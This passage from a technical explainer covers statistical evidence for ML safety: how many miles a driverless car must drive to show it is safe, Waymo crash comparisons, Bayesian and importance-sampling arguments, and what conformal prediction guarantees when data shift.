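Redundancy seems more promising, but its benefit depends on how independently the versions fail, which is hard to test. Suppose several teams write the same program separately, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed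 a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. The failures of a trained model and its checker may not be independent either.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also concluded that testing alone cannot demonstrate such low rates, though a system may well achieve them.

### How many miles would a driverless car need?

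Matching human drivers is a less demanding standard than the one for aircraft. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used US figures for 2013 to calculate how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
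|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than humans, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. The second allows for failures and gives a better car an 80% chance of passing. This second test takes far more miles because it must distinguish two similar rates, and the mileage grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between them. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving.

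A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before release. One company has since covered nearly 275 million miles, but it did so by carrying passengers rather than by testing before release.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

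Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its analysis compares the number of its vehicles in crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected at human drivers' crash rate. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
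|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that federal rules require. The human rates come from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary greatly within a city. It also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% rather than 82%.

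The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. It therefore measures the effect of replacing average driving, and the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver may be smaller.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS instead read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' rate. The result rests on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, according to Carrier Management (2026). The judgments are subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo, but the method avoids guessing how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often.

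The two analyses differ sharply on San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there and 76% fewer in Phoenix, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The analyses count different crashes over different periods, and IIHS used the human crash rate for the whole urban area. But a gap this large suggests the results for single cities depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

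Waymo's fleet has driven enough miles to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers would on the same streets, since no plausible correction would account for a difference of more than 800 crashes. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, although the count is only three. The upper limit on the rate is then 7.8 divided by the mileage, which is still about 86% below the human rate. However, Waymo could not get a police report for every crash, so the true count may be higher than three.

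The mileage is still too low to show that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would lead to about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to reach that confidence. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its freeway mileage is also too low for a comparison.

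### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The calculations so far leave out everything engineers know about a car before it drives. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. But nobody can justify every detail of such a distribution, and when failures are rare, those details strongly affect the answer.

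Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements that engineers can defend, and uses the least favorable prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers engineers who are 90% confident, before any road test, that their car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They want 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, whose death rate per mile is *h*.

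The least favorable prior puts the 90% at exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% just above *h*. The odds in the car's favor start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Over *n* miles without a death, they grow by a factor of about e^(0.99*hn*), so the engineers need

9 × e^(0.99*hn*) = 19,

which gives *n* ≈ 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If they start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million.

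The method's conclusion is only as reliable as the 90% confidence it starts from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence partly on simple safety subsystems without ML, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The record of similar systems can also support this confidence. Even so, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim stronger than the original goal of being 100 times safer.

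To show a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the same engineers would need about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion miles with one. After a death, the least favorable prior puts the 90% at the lowest rate they consider possible, one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so observing one is strong evidence that the car's true rate is higher. Few engineers would believe in such a low rate, and they could reduce the required mileage by justifying a narrower range of possible rates.

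### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most miles driven on roads are uneventful, so engineers learn little from them about rare failures. In simulation, they can concentrate on dangerous situations and cover more miles. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven just over 20 million on roads, as Zhao and colleagues note.

Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the test and corrects for this afterward. If a situation has probability *p*(*x*) on the road and *q*(*x*) in the test, each failure in it counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in one encounter in 10,000. If the car passes 30,000 simulated encounters of this kind, its failure rate in them is at most one in 10,000. These encounters therefore add at most one failure per 100 million encounters to the overall rate. Supporting the same limit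 with a random sample of ordinary encounters would take 300 million encounters without a failure.

This saving depends on knowing how often the situation arises. If children run out ten times as often as assumed, the limit is ten times too low. The simulated child, camera and brakes must also behave like real ones, and the team needs other evidence about the remaining encounters. More runs won't reveal a hazard that nobody included in the simulator.

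Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but a sample of crashes by human drivers cannot include new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

### Which miles count after an update?

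Every limit above assumes that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to ordinary code affects. But retraining can alter all of a network's weights, so a new version may be better on average yet fail in a situation the old one handled.

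Discarding all of the old version's miles after an update wastes evidence, but counting them all assumes that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles the new version needs, depending on how confident engineers are that it is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed and engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

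The last figure is surprisingly high because the least favorable prior assigns the other 20% probability to a case in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. The old version would very likely have a clean record in that case, so its miles cannot rule the case out. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

One compromise is to give earlier miles less weight, as *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does, but engineers then have to justify that weight. Another is to release a vehicle in stages and expand the release as safe operation raises confidence, an approach described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

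Waymo pools the miles driven on all its software releases because splitting them into smaller groups would give less certain results. It assesses each new release separately before deployment and uses the crash statistics as a check afterward. The pool mostly reflects recent software, since the fleet drove about four fifths of the miles after 2024.

From January 2025 to June 2026, the fleet averaged about 12 million miles a month. Human drivers would have had about 46 injury crashes over that distance, so a month driven entirely by one release would be enough to reveal a large improvement or a serious decline. But human drivers would have had only two or three serious-injury crashes, so even if the release had none that month, this could not show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes was lower than theirs.

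## What does conformal prediction promise about a single output?

The road tests in the previous section give one error rate for a whole system. Conformal prediction uses labeled data to attach a set of possible answers to each output. A classifier of tissue images, for example, might return "tumor or connective tissue" for one image and only "tumor" for another. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method guarantees that its sets contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is called coverage.

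The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, and users don't need to know how their data are distributed. But it holds only on average over many cases, and people easily mistake it for a promise about each individual case.

### How the method sets its threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

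1. Train the model, but hold back *n* labeled cases. These form the calibration set.
2. Choose a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that is high when label *y* fits input *x* badly. A simple choice for a classifier is one minus the probability it gives to *y*.
3. Compute this score for each calibration case, using its true label.
4. Take the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold *q*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
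5. For a new input, return every label with a score of at most *q*.

Suppose the scores of ten calibration images are 0.03, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.21, 0.30, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.72. For α = 0.1, *k* is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the threshold is the largest score, 0.72. Each set then contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 28%. If the classifier gives a new image 55% for tumor, 33% for connective tissue and 12% for all other labels combined, the set contains tumor and connective tissue. If it gives 93% for tumor, the set contains only tumor.

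The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. The assumption holds if all the cases come independently from the same population. It may fail if the hospital buys a new scanner after calibration.

We now add the new image's score, computed with its true label, to the ten calibration scores. We don't know this score yet, but by exchangeability it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh. (We can ignore ties, which only raise coverage.) The set misses the true label only if the new score is the largest of the eleven, which has probability 1/11, so coverage is 10/11, or 90.9%. In general, the set contains the true label if the new score is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1 scores, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1). This is at least 1 − α because of how we chose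 *k*.

This proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but accuracy affects the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

The same steps work for a model *f* that predicts a number. If the score is the size of the error, |*y* − *f*(*x*)|, the result is an interval from *f*(*x*) − *q* to *f*(*x*) + *q*. All these intervals have the same width, even though some inputs are harder than others. To adapt the width, engineers can divide each error by the model's uncertainty estimate, *u*(*x*). The interval then extends *q* × *u*(*x*) to either side of the prediction.

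Very low error rates require very large calibration sets. If *k* is greater than *n*, there is no *k*-th smallest score, and the method has to return every possible label. Avoiding this takes at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. The aviation target of one failure in a billion would take about a billion labeled cases, so conformal prediction does not avoid the limits of testing.

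### What if the calibration set was unlucky?

The proof averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, as if a hospital drew a fresh calibration set for every patient. But a hospital would calibrate once and use the same threshold for thousands of patients, so the coverage for those patients depends on which cases happened to be in that calibration set.

With ten calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores came from the lowest 85% of scores in the population, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution, so the chance that it is below *c* is *c*¹⁰. With *n* calibration cases, the distribution is Beta(*n* + 1 − *l*, *l*), where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. This result comes from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012).

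The table applies this formula to a target of 90%.

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | under 0.001% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this effect on a classifier that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. They calibrated it repeatedly with different sets of images. With ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the formula predicts. With 200 images per set, the shortfall disappeared.

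Kladny and colleagues warn that the standard guarantee may give hospitals a false sense of security because it holds for calibration sets of any size. They also argue that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. The second claim seems too pessimistic for 90% coverage, because a slightly higher threshold gives a useful guarantee with 200 cases. The standard threshold for a set of that size is the 181st smallest score. Using the 188th instead gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, by Vovk's formula. This raises average coverage to 93.5%, which makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

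Even 29 cases are enough for 90% coverage with 95% confidence if the threshold is their largest score, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. This is the rule of three again. Vovk notes that these bounds closely resemble those from an ordinary test on held-back data. For 99.9% coverage with the same confidence, a hospital would need about 3,000 cases, which it may not have for a rare disease.

Holding cases back for calibration also leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction uses every case for both. For each new input, it tries every possible label, retrains the model with that label added to the data, and keeps the label if the new case then fits with the others. With 1,000 classes, this means retraining the model 1,000 times for each image.

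Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, made full conformal prediction practical by discarding unlikely labels first and updating only a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model. Their method adds about 30 milliseconds per image on ImageNet, and in experiments its coverage varied less than that of split methods. However, according to Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, full conformal methods cannot guarantee coverage for the particular data sample used without stronger assumptions.

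### Why no method can promise 90% for every input

Even with a huge calibration set, coverage is an average over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, using ranges with 95% coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of older patients.

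A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Vovk proved, in a version of an earlier result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, that no useful method can give one without further assumptions about the data. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every possible image. The guarantee would also have to hold in a second world that differs from ours only in the true label of images almost identical to one particular image. If "almost identical" is narrow enough, the calibration set will almost never contain such an image, so the data will look the same in both worlds and the method will return the same sets. At least 90% of its sets for that image must therefore contain the changed label. The changed label could be any label, so every label must appear in at least 90% of the sets.

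On average, the sets must therefore contain at least 90% of all labels. A method could do equally well without looking at the image, by returning every label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. If the model predicts a number, the intervals must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. The proof does not apply to an input that recurs exactly, because the calibration set can contain many copies of it.

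Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. A method can meet this requirement by providing 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But these intervals can be extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better.

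Average coverage still limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that if average coverage is at least 1 − α, then for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs has coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. For example, if average coverage is 90%, at least half of all inputs have coverage of 80% or more. If it is 99%, at least nine in ten inputs have coverage of 90% or more. The remaining tenth may have lower coverage, and a doctor can't use the bound to identify which patients are in it.

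### Coverage for groups and classes

Guarantees for groups are practical when engineers define the groups in advance. They split the calibration set by group, compute a threshold for each group, and apply the one for the new patient's group. The same proof then applies within each group.

To guarantee coverage for each class, engineers change the method slightly, because the true class of a new case is unknown. They compute a separate threshold for each class, for example, one from calibration images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and another from those of harmless moles. They decide whether to include "melanoma" in a new image's set by comparing that label's score with the melanoma threshold. With a target of 95%, the set will then omit melanoma for at most 5% of melanomas.

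Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee the target coverage for each class. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested it on photographs of seven skin conditions, using five neural networks with about 78% accuracy. They calibrated each network ten times with 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but only because the sets for moles contained the true label more often than required. Coverage was too low for all six other conditions, including melanoma, even though they used adaptive prediction sets, a type of score that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for reducing such imbalances.

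Setting a separate threshold for each condition would fix this, but it requires enough cases of each one. If a condition made up 1% of the images, a calibration set of 500 would contain about five examples, too few for a 90% threshold. Splitting each class further by attributes such as sex and skin color makes the groups even smaller. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with enough extra data for separate thresholds might do better to use it for training.

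A more flexible approach gives each input a weight *w*(*x*) and requires the weighted coverage to be right:

E[*w*(*X*) × (*c* − (1 − α))] = 0,

where E is the average over all cases, and *c* is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. If *w* is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for everyone else, the equation requires coverage of exactly 1 − α among patients under 25. If it had to hold for every possible *w*, it would require the right coverage for every single input, which is impossible. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, therefore let the user choose a limited family of weights, which can describe overlapping groups or gradual changes with age. Their method adjusts the threshold to each input so that coverage is close to the target for every weighting in the family. The guarantee also covers a change in the mix of patients,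 provided that one of the chosen weightings describes it.

This flexibility requires the method to solve an optimization problem for each new input. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also reports that the method's prediction sets were significantly larger than optimal in practice, partly because the guarantee is stronger. Duchi analyzes a version that needs less computation because it learns the varying threshold only once. In that version, the possible shortfall in a group's coverage shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of calibration cases in the group and grows with the number of features that define the family.

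Engineers should also look for poor coverage on kinds of input they didn't list in advance. Checking coverage group by group takes many cases per group, and the result depends on how the groups are drawn. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second classifier to estimate, from the input, the probability that the set will contain the true answer. If coverage were 90% for every input, no classifier could do better than always predicting 90%, so if one does better on new cases, coverage must vary between inputs.

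In one example, this test showed that a standard method's coverage differed from the target by about 7.6 percentage points on average. Apart from sampling error, such an estimate can be too low but not too high, because a better classifier might find a larger gap. A result near zero therefore does not prove that coverage is even.

### Controlling other errors

Coverage treats every miss as equally bad. When a model outlines a tumor in a scan, the share of the tumor it leaves out is a more useful measure. Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to such losses. It requires a setting λ that makes the model's output more cautious, for instance by marking more pixels as tumor, and the loss must never rise as λ rises.

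If the loss can be at most *B*, engineers choose the smallest λ for which the average loss on the calibration set is at most

α − (*B* − α)/*n*.

The small correction allows for the new case having the worst possible loss, *B*. If we add a loss of *B* to the *n* calibration losses, the average of all *n* + 1 is still at most α. With 1,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and *B* = 1, the average calibration loss can be at most 0.0991.

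Angelopoulos and Bates apply this to images of polyps, growths in the gut, and ensure that the model misses at most 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. The model could still meet this target if it missed one polyp in ten completely and outlined the others perfectly. If the main danger is missing a whole polyp, the loss should count the polyps missed completely instead of the pixels missed.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to a higher loss. Risk-controlling prediction sets address this by ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the average loss on new cases is at most α.

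Some losses don't fall steadily as a model becomes more cautious. Consider the share of reported objects that aren't really in the image. A stricter threshold usually removes false reports, but it may remove a true one instead, and then the share rises. Learn then Test handles such losses by treating the choice of setting as a series of statistical tests:

1. List the settings to consider, before looking at the calibration data.
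2. For each setting, assume that its true average loss is above α, and calculate how surprising the calibration results would be if so. For losses between 0 and 1, a simple upper limit on this probability is exp(−2*n*(α − *R*)²), where *R* is the average calibration loss and is below α.
3. Accept the settings for which this probability is low enough, allowing for the number of tests.

Testing many settings requires a correction because, among 1,000 bad settings, some would probably look good by luck. The simplest correction is to test each setting at level δ divided by the number of settings. Another is to order the settings in advance from most to least promising, test each in turn at level δ, and stop at the first failure.

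The stronger guarantee requires a lower average calibration loss. With 1,000 cases and α = δ = 0.1, the ordered tests accept a setting only if this loss is at most about 0.066. With 1,000 settings and the simple correction, the limit is about 0.032. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend sharper tests that accept more settings.

Learn then Test can also control two risks at once. In an example by Angelopoulos and Bates, a model rejects unfamiliar images and returns a set of labels for each of the rest. The procedure searches for a pair of thresholds that wrongly rejects at most 5% of familiar images and gives 90% coverage on those it accepts. SMIRK's developers faced a similar choice with their check for unfamiliar images. If no pair passes the tests, the data do not support both targets, and engineers need a better model, more data or weaker targets.

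### Are the sets small enough to use?

A set that lists every label is always correct but useless. Colombo tested four conformal methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs at a 95% coverage target. The average set contained between 4.9 and 7.4 of the ten labels. Colombo first reduced each photograph to 80 numbers, so a stronger classifier would probably give smaller sets. On a forest-type task, the average was between 1.9 and 3.8 labels.

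The problem is worse when there are only two classes, as in many medical tests. A prediction set can then only be empty or contain one or both classes. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, a doctor could not tell from most of the sets which kind a patient had.

A 90% coverage guarantee does not mean that sets with a single label are right 90% of the time, as Mehrtens and colleagues show. Suppose 90% of the sets contain both classes and the other 10% contain only the wrong one. Coverage is exactly 90%, yet every single-label set is wrong. In their skin-lesion experiment, single-label sets happened to be right more often than the target rate. A better way to select which answers to act on is to use Learn then Test to choose a confidence threshold above which the model's answers are right at a stated rate.

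A large set can still be useful because it shows that the model cannot separate the possibilities, which a single answer would hide. A doctor can respond by ordering another test. A set can also help rule out a diagnosis. If a classifier has 99% coverage for melanoma specifically, at most 1% of melanomas get a set that omits melanoma, however many other labels the sets contain.

A car's braking system has to decide immediately whether to brake, even if its detector returns a set containing both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Braking for every such set could cause many false alarms, and ignoring them could mean hitting someone. For such a system, engineers would do better to control the rates of missed pedestrians and false alarms directly than to guarantee coverage.

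## What happens to a guarantee when operating conditions change?

Test results and prediction sets both depend on data that engineers have already collected. If operating conditions change, the error rates based on that data may become wrong without any visible sign. A formal proof that a network is correct for every input in a region remains valid when conditions change, but a change such as bad weather may push more inputs outside the region, where the proof does not apply.

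### Three kinds of change

Distribution shift can mean a change in the inputs, in how often each answer occurs, or in the relation between the two.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a delivery company that does half its driving at night feeds its pedestrian detector a larger share of dark images than the test set contained, but the detector should still identify a person in a dark image as a person.

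Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while each kind of case looks the same as before. For example, a clinic that sees only suspicious moles has a higher proportion of melanomas than a screening program. The melanomas look no different, but the model's confidence should change. If a pattern is twice as common in melanomas as in harmless moles, a mole with that pattern has a 4% chance of being a melanoma when 2% of the moles examined are melanomas, and a 33% chance when 20% are.

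In concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes. A model may have learned from past orders that a certain customer pays within 60 days. If the supplier starts asking for payment in advance during a crisis, the model's prediction is wrong even though the order looks the same.

Some guarantees still hold after certain changes in operating conditions. Setting a separate threshold for each class preserves coverage under label shift, because the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Separate thresholds for day and night likewise preserve coverage when night driving becomes more common. Neither method helps if the correct answer for the same input changes.

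### How far can coverage fall?

The total variation distance between two distributions *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event *A*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

The total variation distance between the old and new data distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. For a fixed threshold, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer (the coverage) can fall by at most this distance. If coverage was 90% on the old data and the distance is 0.2, coverage on the new data is at least 70%.

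The actual loss may be much smaller. In the earlier example of a detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night, raising the share of night images from 5% to 50% gives a distance of 0.45, but the miss rate rises by only about 9 percentage points. It would rise by 45 points if the detector found everyone by day and no one by night.

Engineers cannot know the distance in advance because it depends on data that don't exist yet, and it is hard to estimate even after new images arrive. Two finite collections of photographs usually have no image in common, so comparing them directly gives an estimate of 1. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, cites a version of the bound by Barber and colleagues that compares only the conformal scores. Scores are single numbers and much easier to compare, but calculating them requires the true labels.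 Engineers with enough labeled new data to do this could measure the coverage directly.

### Eight models in the same pandemic

Lee tested conformal prediction on supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eight models each predicted one detail of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020 and set thresholds for 90% coverage using half of the records from February to July 2020. The table compares coverage on the other half with coverage after July, averaged over 50 training runs with different random seeds.

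| Predicted detail | Possible labels | February–July 2020 | After July 2020 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms of an item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
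| Delivery terms of an order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Each calibration set had more than 35,000 records, so small sample size cannot explain these drops. The averages also hide large differences between training runs. For the shipping point, the median run still had 89.9% coverage, but a minority failed badly. Those runs had looked much like the others on the earlier records.

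Standard shift detectors were not useful for predicting which models would fail. One detector trains a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones, and this classifier was more than 99.9% accurate on all eight tasks. Two other detectors also signaled a shift on every task, although Lee set the threshold for one of them at 0.002, far below the usual 0.1. The strength of the signals was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19.

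The models' own uncertainty was misleading. On the three tasks where coverage dropped most, the models became more confident as it fell. An engineer watching for rising uncertainty would have noticed some of the moderate failures but missed the worst ones.

Lee found that heavy reliance on a model's most important input was a better warning sign of coverage loss. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on the sales document number, and only 2% of its values appeared in both the training and the test data. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, reliance on the most important input had a rank correlation of 0.85 with coverage loss. But the relationship was much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the main study. Lee's proposed limit on reliance also flagged the sales office model, which lost almost no coverage.

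When Lee repeated the test on records from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2.0 points. This suggests that the document number alone doesn't explain the losses in the original test. A new number reveals little about an order, but that weakness seems to have done little harm in an ordinary year. The comparison isn't exact, because the models in the repeated test trained on a different span of data.

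### Reweighting and safety margins

If only the inputs change, engineers can reweight the calibration set to match the new inputs. Each calibration case gets the weight *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) measure how common input *x* is in the old and new data. The threshold is the smallest score *t* such that calibration cases scoring at most *t* carry at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight.

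Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration images show night scenes, but half of all driving now happens at night. Each night image gets a weight of 10 and each day image a weight of about 0.53. The result depends heavily on those 50 night images, so the whole set is only about as informative as 190 images with equal weights.

Reweighting assumes that the right answers for given inputs have not changed and that engineers know the weights or can estimate them well. It also assumes that every kind of input the system now receives appeared in the calibration data. For example, reweighting cannot account for fog if the calibration data contains no examples of it.

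A change of sensor can break the first assumption. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) considers changes that alter how each class looks but not how often it occurs. The same image may then indicate a different label, so reweighting the inputs is generally not enough.

Engineers can instead enlarge the prediction sets in advance. If they can justify a limit ε on the total variation distance, they can calibrate for coverage of 1 − α + ε and still have at least 1 − α after the shift. For a 90% target and a distance of up to 0.05, they would calibrate for 95%. If the distance could reach 0.1, they would need 100% coverage on the old data, which generally means including every label.

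A limit on physical changes can give a more useful margin. Siahkali and colleagues assume that the shift moves each input by at most ρ, and that the score changes by at most *L* times the change in the input. No score can then rise by more than *L*ρ, so adding *L*ρ to the threshold preserves the old coverage. Verifiers use the same Lipschitz argument and face the same weakness, since a large *L* can make the sets too large to use.

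Their experiments show how much coverage a model can lose without such a margin. They calibrated a classifier for 80% coverage on ordinary images of handwritten digits, then altered the images' appearance and added noise. Coverage fell to 72%, 37% and 24% as the noise increased.

They also calibrated on the altered images without their true labels, using the classifier's own answers where it was confident and random labels elsewhere, which raises the threshold. Coverage at the three noise levels was 90%, 76% and 53%, much better than without the method but still below the target at the two stronger levels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method gave 93% coverage under a mild shift with an average of 15 labels per set, while calibration with true labels gave about 80% coverage with six.

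### Adjusting the threshold after every case

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate α*ₜ* and updates it after each case:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

Here err*ₜ* is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly the working rate adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.001.

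If α*ₜ* falls below 0, the method returns every label and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the method returns an empty set and is sure to miss. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over *T* cases gives the long-run bound

|miss rate − α| ≤ (1 + γ)/(γ*T*).

With γ = 0.01, the miss rate after 10,000 cases is within about one percentage point of the target, whatever happens to the data.

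A method can stay close to its target miss rate over the long run and still fail every patient for an hour. Suppose a clinic's model covers 400 easy cases in a row. The working rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the sets shrink. If a faulty scanner then makes the model wrong about every patient, the method can miss 56 patients in a row before it returns every label. The miss rate over all 456 patients is 12%, close to the target, but if the clinic sees 50 patients an hour, the misses continue for more than an hour. A larger γ would shorten such a run but make the sets fluctuate more.

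The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A company learns an order's payment terms when someone enters them, but a car usually gets no confirmation that an object was a pedestrian.

In Lee's study, adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks, but it made the prediction sets much larger. The sets contained about 30% of the 45 labels for the shipping condition, which Lee considered usable, and between 74% and 89% of the 459 labels for the sales group. Quarterly retraining raised coverage by 19 percentage points for the shipping condition but only from 0% to 2.2% for the sales group. The retraining results come from a single random seed, and none was statistically significant after correction for testing three tasks.

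### Checking an old model with fresh labels

Engineers can use a small set of newly labeled cases to recalibrate without knowing what changed. Ordinary conformal prediction on these cases restores average coverage, but the average can still hide failures on unfamiliar inputs.

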